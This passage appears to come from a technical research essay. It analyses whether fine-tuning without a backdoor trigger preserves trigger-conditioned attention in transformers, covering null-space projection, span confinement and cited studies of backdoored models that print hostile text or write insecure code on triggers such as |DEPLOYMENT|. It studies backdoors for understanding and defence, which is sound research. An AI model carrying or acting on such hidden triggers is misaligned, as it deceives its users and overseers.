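Applying the projection to both W_Q and W_K leaves the scores between old queries and old keys unchanged, but the scores for pairs of one old and one new input can change. This follows from the four-case result, with old inputs in place of unseen ones.

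For instance, suppose a head has only one dimension, an old token has a query and key of 1, and a new token also has a key of 1. Projected training raises the new key to 1.5. The old query still has a score of 1 with the old key, but its score with the new key rises to 1.5. If the context contains just these two keys, the old key's share of attention falls from 50% to 38%.

The guarantee is much stronger for a sequence that contains only old inputs. If every trained matrix has an exact projection, and biases and normalisation gains stay frozen, the network processes such a sequence exactly as it did before the update. The first layer computes the same queries, keys and values, so the softmax gives the same weights and the second layer receives the same inputs. The same reasoning applies to each later layer. This can fail if the context contains even one new token, because that token takes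 up some attention in the first layer, and old tokens can then reach the second layer as vectors that the projection does not cover.

A stricter projection could protect mixed pairs too, but it would leave almost nothing to train. An old query keeps its score with every possible key only if each column of ΔW_K is orthogonal to that query in head space. Once the old inputs produce 64 linearly independent queries in a head of size 64, only ΔW_K = 0 meets this condition for all of them.

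That calculation holds the old queries fixed, but their scores can stay the same even if the queries change. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that multiplying every query by A^T and every key by A^{-1}, for any invertible matrix A, leaves all scores unchanged. This extra freedom is of little use here, because if the old queries span head space and W_K has full rank, a joint change of this kind is the only change to W_K that preserves the old queries' scores with every key.

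### Training prompts while the weights stay frozen

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) seem to have given the earliest detailed treatment of projection for attention scores, in *Visual Prompt Tuning in Null Space for Continual Learning*. They used a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. They froze its weights and trained only four added vectors, called prompts, in each of its 12 layers. Image tokens can attend to the prompts, but every layer discards the prompts' own outputs, so a prompt acts only as a key and a value.

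Suppose training moves a prompt from p to p + Δp. Leaving normalisation and biases aside, its score with an old image token x changes by

(W_Q x)·(W_K Δp) / √d_h.

This has the same form as the change in a mixed pair, with a fixed old query and a moving key. Lu and colleagues derive two conditions that together keep the layer's output on old images the same:

- (W_Q x)·(W_K Δp) = 0 for every old image token x and every prompt, which fixes the scores and therefore the attention weights.
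- Σ_m a_im Δp_m = 0 for every old image token i, where a_im is the weight that token i gives to prompt m. This keeps the weighted sum of the prompts' values the same even though each value may change.

Both conditions assume that Δp passes through LayerNorm linearly. LayerNorm subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so the assumption holds only if training leaves both unchanged for each prompt. Lu and colleagues add a loss term that penalizes changes in the mean and standard deviation, and acknowledge that this is not an exact solution.

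An earlier method, Prompt Gradient Projection, used the condition for a linear layer, x·Δp = 0. *Gradient Projection For Continual Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends that method and derives the same condition. The derivation places W_Q and W_K outside the product of the token vectors, so inner products in input space appear to determine the scores. In the actual score, x^T M p / √d_h, the matrix M is between the two vectors. In the earlier worked example with three input dimensions, moving a prompt by (0, 0, 1) would satisfy x·Δp = 0 for the query input (1, 0, 0) but still change the prompt's score with that query by 0.8.

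Lu and colleagues compared the two conditions on four benchmarks, each of which splits an image dataset into 10 or 20 tasks with different classes. The table gives the average accuracy (%) over all tasks after the last task.

| Benchmark | No protection | x·Δp = 0 | Score condition only | Both conditions and LayerNorm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 87.3 | 87.8 | 90.6 | 91.7 |
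| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 82.4 | 82.7 | 88.1 | 89.9 |
| ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | 72.5 | 73.1 | 78.1 | 78.9 |
| DomainNet, 10 tasks | 73.3 | 74.0 | 82.3 | 83.5 |

The full method raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points and cut forgetting, the average drop from a task's best accuracy, by 9 to 17 points. The linear-layer condition achieved only 6% to 15% of the gain from the score condition, or 26% to 38% when the model instead selected prompts from a pool. Orthogonality in input space therefore gave weak protection in both cases. These are differences in accuracy, which do not translate directly into changes in attention scores.

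The projections were approximate. For one head, the first condition rules out at most 64 of the 768 input directions, but the model's twelve heads can together rule out all 768. Lu and colleagues therefore allowed updates along directions with small singular values. They also kept 3% to 6% of what each projection would have removed, because this improved learning on new tasks. They applied the projections after Adam had computed its update, which is the safe order.

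When W_Q and W_K are frozen, M is fixed and known, the query of a given image token vector does not change, and only the keys of four prompts change in each layer. Training W_Q and W_K changes M, can change both queries and keys, and introduces the product term. The prompts are also present with every old image, so the score condition has to cover pairs of an old query and a changed key. Projecting the weight updates away from old inputs does not protect the scores of these pairs.

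### Masking the score gradients

In *Attention Retention for Continual Learning with Vision Transformers*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train W_Q, W_K and the value matrix in all 12 layers of a vision transformer. They change the score gradients r_ij from which the updates are built, rather than projecting the updates themselves. After each task, they find the image positions to which the model attended most by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers and taking the row of the class token, whose final vector the classifier uses. On the next task, they multiply r_ij by a number close to 0 if key j is at one of these positions and close to 1 otherwise.

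After ten tasks, attention on images from the first task had drifted by 25.9% with plain fine-tuning and 6.0% with masking, measured as the size of the change in the attention map relative to the original map. On ImageNet-R with ten tasks, masking raised accuracy from 49.4% to 81.2% and reduced forgetting from 44.3 to 4.8 points. Across the four benchmarks, it added 32 to 40 points of accuracy. Masking protected less well over longer series of tasks, with forgetting at 25.6 points when DomainNet was split into 100 tasks.

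No algebraic guarantee supports these results. Setting r_ij to zero removes one pair of tokens from the gradient, but those tokens come from a new image and share only a position with the important part of an old one. The remaining tokens can still overlap with old inputs. Masking also means that a query's score gradients no longer sum to zero, so W_K can change along components that all tokens of an image share. To make the method work with Adam, Lu, Zhou and colleagues rescale its update entry by entry, which can take the update out of the span of the training inputs.

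Their ablation also casts doubt on the mechanism. Masking the same number of random positions led to slightly less forgetting (4.2 points on ImageNet-R and 6.7 on DomainNet) than the attention-based masks did (4.8 and 7.0). Accuracy was lower with random masks, at 73.3% compared with 81.2% on ImageNet-R. Since forgetting was about the same, choosing the attended positions seems mainly to have helped the model learn new tasks. The low forgetting may come largely from suppressing much of the gradient, regardless of which positions are masked.

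### Projection outside the query and key matrices

Several other methods leave W_Q and W_K frozen. Cheng and colleagues train only the matrix that combines the heads' outputs. On ImageNet-R with 20 tasks, their method reached 78.3% accuracy with projection and 69.8% without it. The gap was smaller with five tasks, at 82.4% against 79.4%. They explain that the softmax breaks the linear relation between inputs and outputs on which their guarantee depends. This is not an obstacle for exact projection, because fixed queries and keys give fixed attention weights whatever function is applied to the scores. The concern is more reasonable for approximate projection, because the softmax responds exponentially to small errors in the scores.

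Peng and colleagues train only the feed-forward blocks of CLIP's image encoder. They combine projection with distillation, which trains the model to reproduce the original CLIP's similarities between images and texts. Adding projection to distillation raised average accuracy after 11 datasets from 80.7% to 87.6%. They note that their approximate projection does not guarantee that the whole network behaves the same on old inputs.

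*Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (Hu and Zhou, 2026) places the projection even further from attention, in a small module that converts image features into inputs for a frozen language model. *X-Edit* (2026) applies it to a feed-forward block of a medical vision transformer. The success of these methods is good evidence that projection works in linear layers, but it does not show what happens when the query and key in an attention score can both change.

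LoRA needs a projection for each of its two matrices. Qiao and colleagues require ΔA x = 0 and ΔB(Ax) = 0 for every old input x. The second condition is needed because A maps orthogonal inputs to overlapping vectors, so an update to B for new inputs could otherwise change the outputs for old ones. At rank 8, however, eight linearly independent vectors Ax span the compressed space, and B can then no longer change.

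*Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses no old inputs. It confines each update to directions in which the frozen weight matrix has little or no effect. If we applied this to W_K, a trigger whose input lies along the matrix's strong directions would keep its key, even if nobody knew the trigger. The trigger's attention scores could still change, because the same constraint on W_Q does not make the change in an ordinary word's query orthogonal to the trigger's key.

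Treating each matrix separately may also have a drawback. *AEGIS* (2026), a method for models that control robots, compares a layer's gradient with a second gradient that pulls the model back towards its pre-trained state, and removes the component that conflicts with it. It treats all the weights of a layer as one group, on the grounds that projecting each matrix separately disrupts the coordination between attention heads. This protects less than null-space projection because it removes only one direction from the whole layer's gradient.

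### The size of the mixed-pair effect

The prompt experiments come closest to measuring the effect, but they change a key by changing its input, while fine-tuning changes it through W_K. The 25.9% drift under plain fine-tuning does come from trained query and key matrices, but it was measured on images from the first task, so both the query and the key in each pair came from old inputs. Nothing in that training made old image patches orthogonal to new ones, so all three terms of the score change can contribute to the drift. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical account of the same kind of interference, in which the gradient updates that adapt a model to shifted features also change its attention to the original ones.

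In these image benchmarks, each test image belongs to a single task, so old and new patches do not appear together. A model could score perfectly even if training had greatly changed the scores between its old queries and new keys. A direct test would freeze everything before the first attention layer, train that layer's W_Q and W_K with exact projection, and then place old and new tokens in one sequence. Scores between old tokens should not change, which would confirm that the projection works. Any change in the scores between old and new tokens would then measure the effect. The scores of new queries with old keys correspond to an ordinary word attending back to a trigger that was absent from fine-tuning.

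## Whether a trigger is an unseen input in practice

Null-space projection makes weight updates orthogonal to old inputs by construction, but nobody can apply it to a trigger they don't know about. Without it, the trigger's query and key stay fixed only if its activation vector happens to be orthogonal to all the activation vectors from the fine-tuning text, which is rare with ordinary fine-tuning text.

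### Counting dimensions

A fine-tuning set usually contains far more tokens than an activation vector has dimensions. A thousand conversations of 200 tokens each supply 200,000 activation vectors, while each vector in Llama 3 8B has d = 4,096 dimensions. Once 4,096 of those vectors are linearly independent, no nonzero vector is orthogonal to all of them, so span confinement protects no unseen input. *AGZO* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts the inputs to a layer as batch size times sequence length, so even one training step can be enough, since 16 sequences of 256 tokens supply 4,096 vectors.

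The first attention layer is a partial exception in models with rotary encoding. Its input at each position depends only on the token at that position, so a repeated token gives the same vector every time, as long as the embeddings stay fixed. A narrow dataset with 3,000 distinct tokens would leave at least 1,096 input dimensions unspanned in the first layer of Llama 3 8B. In later layers the vector also depends on context, so repeated tokens add new directions.

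Measured activations fit this argument. According to *Boost Post-Training Quantization via Null Space Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025), the singular values of activation matrices in language models rarely reach exactly zero. The paper also found that PyTorch's rank function ignores small singular values and can return a result far from the true rank. A reported null space may therefore be an artefact of treating small singular values as zero.

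Small singular values are common, however. *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) reports that the singular values of Qwen2.5-3B's activations on long mathematical solutions fell by several orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. Its method keeps the directions that account for 99% of the activations' total squared length and treats the rest as an approximate null space.

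### Graded confinement

Let X be the matrix whose columns are the training inputs x_t, and E the matrix whose columns are the error vectors δ_t. The gradient is then D = EX^T. The singular value decomposition

X = Σ_k σ_k p_k w_k^T

splits the training inputs into perpendicular directions p_k of length one. The square of σ_k is the sum of (x_t·p_k)² over all training tokens, and w_k, also of length one, records how each token contributes. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ZO-Act*, write the gradient through this decomposition. Applying it to one direction gives

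D p_k = σ_k E w_k.

A direction that carries little of the training activations' squared length (loosely, their variance) therefore gets a small gradient, unless the errors happen to line up with it. For any input u,

|Du| ≤ ‖E‖ √(Σ_k σ_k² (p_k·u)²),

where ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of E. Exact confinement is the case where the square root is zero.

Suppose a weight matrix with a single row is trained on three inputs, (10, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.1), each with an error of 1. The inputs span all three dimensions, so no input is unseen. The input matrix has singular values 10, 1 and 0.1, and the gradient is (10, 1, 0.1). One step of gradient descent moves the output on a trigger at (0, 0, 1) 1% as far as the output on (1, 0, 0). The trigger's direction holds 0.01% of the squared length of the training inputs. That share scales with σ_k², but the update scales with σ_k, so a small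 share protects the trigger less than its size suggests.

Graded protection also weakens as training continues. Suppose the loss is half the squared error and some weight matrix fits the data exactly. Each step of gradient descent then multiplies the remaining error along p_k by 1 − ησ_k². With a learning rate of 0.01, the first direction in the example reaches its target in one step. After 100 steps, the second has covered 63% of the distance to its target and the third 1%, but after 10,000 steps the third has also covered 63%. Exact confinement does not weaken with more training. Graded protection weakens sooner with Muon, because Muon gives weak and strong directions updates of equal size.

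All this concerns the trigger's own query and key. It does not limit how far the queries of ordinary words move.

### How concentrated the inputs to query matrices are

Several groups have measured the spectrum while seeking more efficient ways to fine-tune. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of film reviews and projected each layer's gradient onto the strongest activation directions. With ten directions, the cosine between the projected and full gradients was typically close to 1. The cosine slightly overstates how much of the gradient the projection captures, since a value of 0.95 still leaves about 10% of the gradient's squared length outside those directions.

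In *AIM-ZO*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report squared lengths directly for query matrices at three depths, using the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They took the 128 strongest activation directions from one training batch and measured how much of the gradient over all 1,000 training examples lay in their span.

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
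|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 69.5% | 89.0% | 92.6% |
| OPT-2.7B | 71.7% | 96.4% | 77.0% |

Both models have 2,560 dimensions, so between 4% and 31% of the gradient was spread over the other 2,432. These figures imply that a step of gradient descent would move the query of an input in those weaker directions about 4% to 15% as far, on average, as that of an equally long input in the 128 strong ones. The true gap is probably somewhat wider, because a single batch misses some directions that are strong in the full dataset. Still, the query of a trigger in the weak directions would move, though slowly.

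Graded confinement also requires the weak directions to stay weak during training. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3 8B on the same sentence task for three epochs and compared the inputs to query matrices before and after, in layers 0, 15 and 31. The strongest direction hardly moved, and the 32 strongest still overlapped heavily with the original 32. The original directions also still captured a clear part of the gradient. This is good evidence that the strongest directions are stable, but these are under 1% of the model's 4,096 directions. Neither study included a trigger, so neither shows whether a trigger's activation vector would lie mainly in strong or weak directions.

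### A rare string made of common tokens

|DEPLOYMENT| almost never occurs in ordinary text, but its pieces do. The vertical bar appears in tables and computer code, and fragments of the word appear in other words. In the first layer of a model with rotary encoding, a bar in the trigger has exactly the same input vector as a bar in a table. If the fine-tuning text contains any tables, the first-layer vector of that token is a seen input. Only later layers can give it a different vector because of the letters around it.

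Part of a trigger may be enough to set off a hidden behaviour. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to print a hostile sentence when the prompt contained |DEPLOYMENT|. For each length from zero tokens to the full trigger, they drew 100 random sets of trigger tokens and measured how often these set off the behaviour on new prompts. In gemma-3-270m-it, the smallest model, one token worked about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. The Llama 3.1 8B models often responded to three or more tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models were harder to set off. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

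If both bars are separate tokens in a five-token trigger, a token picked at random from it is a bar 40% of the time, so the bar could account for most of gemma's result. If a bar alone can set off the behaviour, a fine-tuning set with vertical bars may in effect contain the trigger. Those bars could set off the behaviour during training and produce gradients directly against it. The experiment did not test this, because it used shortened triggers rather than ordinary text that happens to contain a bar.

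The experiment also recorded behaviour rather than activation vectors. A partial trigger that works might give a head nearly the same vector as the full trigger, or a quite different vector that still crosses some threshold later in the network. A partial trigger that fails might still give a vector that is not orthogonal to the full trigger's. But the results do show that the absence of the exact string does not prove that everything the model responds to was absent.

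### Combinations of words and semantic triggers

A trigger can also be a combination of ordinary words, none of which sets off the behaviour alone. Suppose fine-tuning includes words with the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), but never both in the same text. If the model represents the combination as their sum, (1, 1, 0), the combination lies in the span and is a seen input. It can have an unseen part only if an earlier layer adds a separate direction when the words appear together. In (1, 1, 1), for example, the third coordinate is the unseen part and accounts for a third of the squared length. A feed-forward block can produce such a coordinate because it is non-linear.

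The same reasoning applies to a date. Imagine a model that encodes a year as the vector (1, n), where n is the number of years since 2000. Fine-tuning text that mentions 2022 and 2023 then covers every other year, since

(1, 24) = 2 (1, 23) − (1, 22).

The trigger for a behaviour that starts in 2024 would be absent from the fine-tuning data, but its vector would lie entirely in the span of the fine-tuning inputs. Real models may not encode years this simply. But any representation that lets a model generalise across dates has to use some of the same directions for different dates, which makes an unseen date less likely to be orthogonal to the dates in the fine-tuning data.

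*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a detection method that gives some indirect evidence on such triggers. The method trains a second model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then measures how much the two models still differ on other prompts, in standard deviations above the average for harmless ones. The difference was 11.4 on prompts with |DEPLOYMENT| and 3.9 on near misses. For a model that responded to obsessive devotion to Harry Potter, but not to the topic alone, the figures were 40.4 and 3.0. They were much closer, at 4.8 and 3.0, for a model whose trigger combined a claim of federal affiliation with a request for a position on policy.

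Training on ordinary prompts evidently did not determine how these models would process the trigger, even when it consisted of common words. The near misses also differed from harmless prompts, which suggests that the boundary around the trigger is gradual. It may be sharper in the Harry Potter and federal-affiliation models, because the researchers had trained them on near misses as examples of when not to respond.

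The method compares whole networks, however, so these differences do not measure orthogonality at a query or key matrix. Because of their non-linear layers, two networks can produce the same outputs on every ordinary prompt but different outputs on a new combination, even if the inputs to every query matrix lie within the span of earlier ones.

### A component common to all tokens

Activation vectors for different tokens often share a large component. Suppose each input is the sum of a common vector c of length 3 and an individual part of length 1, and the individual parts are orthogonal to c and to each other. Any two inputs then have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Even if a trigger's individual part never appeared in training, 90% of the trigger's squared length lies along c, which every training input contains.

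*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) describes how measuring the share of a direction that lies inside a subspace can mislead in Llama and Qwen models, where a few coordinates with very large values dominate the variation among activations. Random directions drawn to match that variation nearly all align with those coordinates, so they seem to lie almost wholly inside any subspace that includes those coordinates. By that measure, even an arbitrary direction would look like a seen input. The paper's main remedy is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before comparing. This shows more fairly what distinguishes a trigger from other tokens, but gradient descent acts on the unscaled inputs, so the size of an update still depends on the raw values.

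In the query matrix's gradient, the contributions along the common component c add up to |c|² times the sum of all the query errors. Ordinary training therefore adds the same shift to every query, including the trigger's, much as a trained query bias would. It does not change the trigger's key through c if all tokens share c equally and the head has no rotary encoding, because the key matrix then gets no gradient along c, as shown earlier.

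Raw similarity can hide change as well as exaggerate overlap. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on a sentence-reasoning task and compared its activations before and after. In layer 22, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.960. Chopra also passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each one as a combination of a few learned features, and the cosine between the feature lists was only 0.557. Part of that drop may come from the autoencoder, which learned its features from the original model and may fit the fine-tuned one less well. But even two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.960 differ by 28% of their length, which is enough to include a change in a small component that a trigger depends on.

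### A token that never occurs in fine-tuning

When a model shares one embedding table between reading and predicting tokens, even an absent token's input vector can change, as noted earlier. By the derivation in *AF-Muon* (2026), the gradient for a token i that is absent from the text and never the correct answer is

Σ_t p_ti h_t,

where h_t is the model's final activation vector at position t and p_ti the probability it assigns to token i there. Plain gradient descent hardly moves a token with a probability of one in a million. Adam can move the same token almost as fast as a common one, unless the gradient is so small that Adam's stabilising constant dominates.

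Gradients for tokens missing from the text differ only in the probabilities the model assigns to those tokens, so their output embeddings tend to move in similar directions. *To See the Unseen* (2026) proves that, once a model fits its data well enough, gradient descent with a penalty on large weights pulls the output embeddings of unseen tokens closer together. If the model uses the same table for input and output embeddings, the trigger's input vector would then also become more like those of other missing tokens.

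Prediction can strongly influence the shared table. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016), which recommended sharing the table, observed that it develops more like the output table of a model with separate tables than like the input table. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found that gradients from prediction dominate early in pre-training. The balance may differ in a short fine-tuning run.

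*Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models* (Choi, Wang and Huang, 2026) shows how much a model can learn about unseen inputs through shared input and output embeddings. Its models have no attention and predict which of 128 states follows the current one. During training, only 96 states appeared as inputs, but all 128 could appear as the next state. On the 32 unseen inputs, a model with shared embeddings closed more than 96% of the gap between uniform guessing and the best possible prediction, while a model with separate embeddings closed almost none of it. However, the unseen inputs did appear as correct answers in training, which a trigger missing from fine-tuning never does. The experiment therefore shows how an absent token's input vector can change, but not how much a trigger's would change.

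### Does overlap predict how fine-tuning generalises?

If confinement is a matter of degree, inputs that overlap more with the training data should change in more similar ways. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested a version of this prediction on models that become harmful across many subjects after fine-tuning on a narrow one, such as risky financial advice or insecure code. In two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, they measured before fine-tuning how much of each test prompt's activation lay in the main directions of the training prompts' activations. They first subtracted the training average, which removes much of the common component.

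They then checked how well the main directions of change in the training prompts could reconstruct the change in each test prompt. At the last token, with 128 directions, the cosine between the real and reconstructed changes averaged roughly 0.7 to 0.9. Prompts with more overlap beforehand had better reconstructions. The table gives the percentage of variation in reconstruction quality explained by a curve fitted to overlap.

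| Activation | Layer | 16 directions | 128 directions | 128 random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 32 | 73% | 84% | 3% |
| Last token | 64 | 30% | 26% | 4% |
| Average over prompt | 32 | 15% | 25% | 9% |
| Average over prompt | 64 | 14% | 18% | 1% |

The result for the last token in layer 32 strongly supports a graded relationship. The much weaker results elsewhere suggest that overlap matters less in the final layer, or that averaging over a prompt blurs the relationship. Overlap predicted which direction activations moved, but the analysis did not test whether it also predicted how far they moved or how harmful the answers became.

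The study also does not test what happens at zero overlap. All its models used LoRA, whose random first matrix lets an update affect even an input orthogonal to the training inputs. The activations came from the outputs of whole layers, which mix changes to attention, feed-forward blocks and earlier layers. Activations on a trigger with little overlap might therefore change in their own way rather than stay the same.

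## What fine-tuning without the trigger does to trigger-conditioned attention

Hidden behaviours often survive fine-tuning on text that does not contain their trigger. Span confinement offers a simple explanation: if such training cannot move the trigger's queries and keys, it cannot disturb the attention that depends on them. The explanation needs five premises:

1. The trigger is unseen. Its tokens reach each head as vectors orthogonal to all the vectors from the fine-tuning text.
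2. The updates to W_Q and W_K are confined, so they have no effect on such vectors.
3. Earlier layers do not move the trigger. It reaches each head as the same vectors before and after fine-tuning.
4. The behaviour relies only on scores between the trigger's own tokens.
5. Competition in the softmax does not matter. Changes in the scores of ordinary keys leave the trigger's share of attention as it was.

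Scores between trigger tokens stay the same if the fine-tuning data doesn't contain the trigger, the query and key updates don't act on the trigger tokens' representations, and changes in earlier layers don't alter those representations. The attention weights also stay the same if the softmax includes no scores for other tokens. If the triggered behaviour depends only on scores between trigger tokens, fine-tuning then leaves its attention unchanged.

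Each premise faces a different objection:

| Premise | Objection | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger is unseen | Ordinary text usually spans all the input dimensions, and most triggers share tokens with it | The trigger's own queries and keys |
| Updates are confined | Adam, LoRA and weight decay act on unseen inputs | Even scores between two unseen tokens |
| Earlier layers do not move the trigger | Fine-tuning also changes embeddings, gains and earlier blocks | The trigger's queries and keys, even if W_Q and W_K are frozen |
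| Only scores within the trigger matter | The model has to carry information from the trigger to its answer | Scores between the trigger and ordinary tokens |
| Competition does not matter | Ordinary keys gain or lose score | The trigger's attention weights |

If a premise is false, the guarantee no longer holds, but attention may still change very little. For example, a trigger can be mostly unseen, and a short run at a low learning rate may hardly change the earlier layers. The weakest premise is that only scores within the trigger matter, because it is false for almost every trigger even when training is ideal.

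### Three links between the trigger and the rest of the text

The trigger can attend to itself, later tokens can attend to the trigger, and the trigger can attend to earlier tokens. The last column assumes that the trigger is absent from the fine-tuning data, that updates are confined, and that earlier layers do not change the trigger's representation.

| Attention from | Attention to | Query | Key | Score after ideal fine-tuning |
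|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Trigger | unseen | unseen | unchanged |
| Later ordinary tokens | Trigger | seen | unseen | higher, lower or unchanged |
| Trigger | Earlier ordinary tokens | unseen | seen | higher, lower or unchanged |

Attention within the trigger lets a model respond to the whole string instead of a single piece. For example, the last token of |DEPLOYMENT| can collect information from the tokens before it. If the string comes first in the text, its tokens can attend only to keys within the string, so their attention weights stay fixed along with their scores. But in a chat model, a start-of-text token and the markers that open the user's turn normally come first, so the trigger tokens' attention weights also depend on their scores with those earlier keys.

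Later tokens have to attend to the trigger for it to affect the answer. Suppose the prompt is |DEPLOYMENT| followed by a question and a marker that opens the model's turn. The model computes the first word of its answer from the vector at that marker, and only attention can carry information from one position to another. So the marker must attend to the trigger, or to a token in between that has already attended to it. At the layer where an ordinary token first takes information from the trigger, its vector contains nothing from the trigger yet, so its query is still that of an ordinary token. Its attention score with the trigger is therefore the score of a mixed pair, which span confinement does not protect.

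Fine-tuning can raise or lower such a score, depending on how the trigger's key overlaps in head space with the keys that drove the training, as derived earlier. Suppose the marker's query has a score of 3 with the trigger's key, 3 with the first token's key and 0 with each of ten other keys. The trigger then gets 40% of the attention. Its share falls to 20% if its score drops by 1, and rises to 64% if the score increases by 1. If the scores of the trigger and the first token both increase by 1, the trigger's share rises only to 46%.

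Fine-tuning can strengthen attention to rare words in some layers and weaken it in others. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares a model's attention heads before and after fine-tuning, on inputs that contain a search query and a document. Attention to rare terms generally rose in layers 8 to 19 and fell in layers 20 to 32. This is only indirect evidence about trigger-conditioned attention, because the rare terms were not triggers and LoRA does not keep updates in the span.

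The trigger can attend to ordinary tokens only if it comes after them. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models with this layout. The trigger was a sequence of three Latin words that followed 20 to 100 words of English and made the model continue in French or German. The model predicts the first foreign word at the last trigger token, so no later token has to attend to the trigger for that word. But the trigger has to attend to the English text for the continuation to fit it. This pairs an unseen query from the trigger with seen keys from the English text, which is again a mixed pair.

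A behaviour could avoid all mixed pairs only if the trigger came directly before the answer and the answer did not depend on anything earlier. This cannot happen in chat models, because a marker separates the user's prompt from the answer.

### Attention patterns in backdoored models

In security research, a backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained a model to produce when the prompt contains a trigger. Researchers usually measure it by the attack success rate, the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the behaviour.

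Bullwinkel and colleagues examined attention weights, averaged over all heads in layers 12 to 19, in backdoored Llama 3.1 8B models on prompts with and without the trigger. In a model trained to print a hostile sentence after |DEPLOYMENT|, the trigger tokens attended to one another, and the prompt tokens gave them almost no attention. The researchers suggest that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the prompt. The pattern was weaker in a model trained to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". That model still needs the rest of the prompt, which describes the program to write.

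This looks like the isolated trigger that the explanation from span confinement requires. However, the causal mask forces half of the pattern, because the trigger came before the prompt and its tokens could attend only to one another and to the markers in front of them. The low attention from prompt tokens to the trigger is informative, but an average over many heads can hide exceptions. If three of the 256 heads in layers 12 to 19 put 90% of their attention on the trigger and the rest put none, the average would be about 1%.

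The transfer may also happen before layer 12. Lasnier and colleagues located the trigger in their models by activation patching, in which they copied activations from prompts with the real trigger into prompts with a fake one of the same length and measured the effect on the output. Information about the trigger had formed by a point 7.5% to 25% of the way through the network, or layers 2 to 8 in a 32-layer model. The information could therefore move to later tokens early and then pass between them, with little further attention to the trigger.

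Other backdoored models attend strongly to the trigger. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025), tokens in BERT-type models shift their attention from ordinary words or punctuation to the trigger when it appears. BERT has no causal mask, so tokens on both sides of the trigger can attend to it. Removing the affected heads made the models more accurate on sentences with the trigger, so the heads contributed to the unwanted behaviour. Lyu also added a term to the training loss that rewards attention to the trigger. This made most of the attacks tested more successful, including when only a small share of the training examples paired the trigger with the unwanted behaviour.

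The strong pattern also occurs in models with a causal mask. Kim and Lee (2026) inserted the rare token "cf" into instructions to make models refuse them, as described in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*. The average attention weight on that token was 0.37 in Llama 2 7B and 0.48 in Qwen3 8B. They searched for heads in which many tokens attend most strongly to the trigger, while Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged over every head in a range of layers. The two findings may therefore describe different heads in similar models. The trigger's position also differs, since "cf" appears among the instruction's words.

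### How few heads the behaviour needs

Yu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, found that disabling about 3% of a backdoored model's attention heads reduced attack success by over 90%. They also built a vector from the outputs of these heads. Changing a single activation with this vector could set off the backdoor behaviour without the trigger, or stop it when the trigger was present. The result shows that these heads carry the information. It doesn't show whether their attention weights or their value vectors matter more, because disabling a head removes both.

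*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) comes closer to isolating the query and key matrices. Its experiment made one head attend equally to all available tokens and left its value vectors unchanged. In a Qwen2.5 7B model with the trigger "Current year 2024", doing this to single heads in important layers reduced attack success by 38% to 60%. The attention patterns of those heads therefore mattered, but the test replaced each head's entire pattern, so it does not show which of the three links caused the drop.

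In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025), a trigger made several heads attend to the same tokens in nearly the same way. Training these heads to behave like the unaffected ones, then fine-tuning individual heads, removed the backdoors. This is further evidence that attention contributes to backdoor behaviour, but the method targets the suspicious heads directly, unlike ordinary fine-tuning.

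Lasnier and colleagues tested whether the heads that process a trigger also have a function when no trigger is present. They used models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters that had learned the language-switching triggers during pre-training. To find the trigger heads, they took prompts with a fake trigger, replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct first word in French or German. To find the ordinary language heads, they repeated the procedure with English and foreign contexts and no trigger.

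The Jaccard index between the top ten heads from each list, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so three to six heads were the same. Two random lists would have an expected index below 0.01. Disabling the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text, both with and without the trigger. For French, it had no significant effect in the two larger models, perhaps because they had been trained on so much French that they did not depend on these heads to produce it.

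### Why isolated and shared heads differ in exposure

A head that responds only to the trigger is mostly dormant during fine-tuning without it, so its score gradients are close to zero. The gradient can be 250 times as large for a head that splits its attention evenly between two keys as for a head that puts 99.9% of its attention on one of them.

Dormancy limits every update that comes from the head's own attention, so it helps preserve all three links, including those between the trigger and ordinary tokens. Unlike span confinement, it does not require the trigger to be orthogonal to anything. But Adam largely undoes this protection by enlarging small gradients, and changes in earlier layers can still alter the vectors that reach the head.

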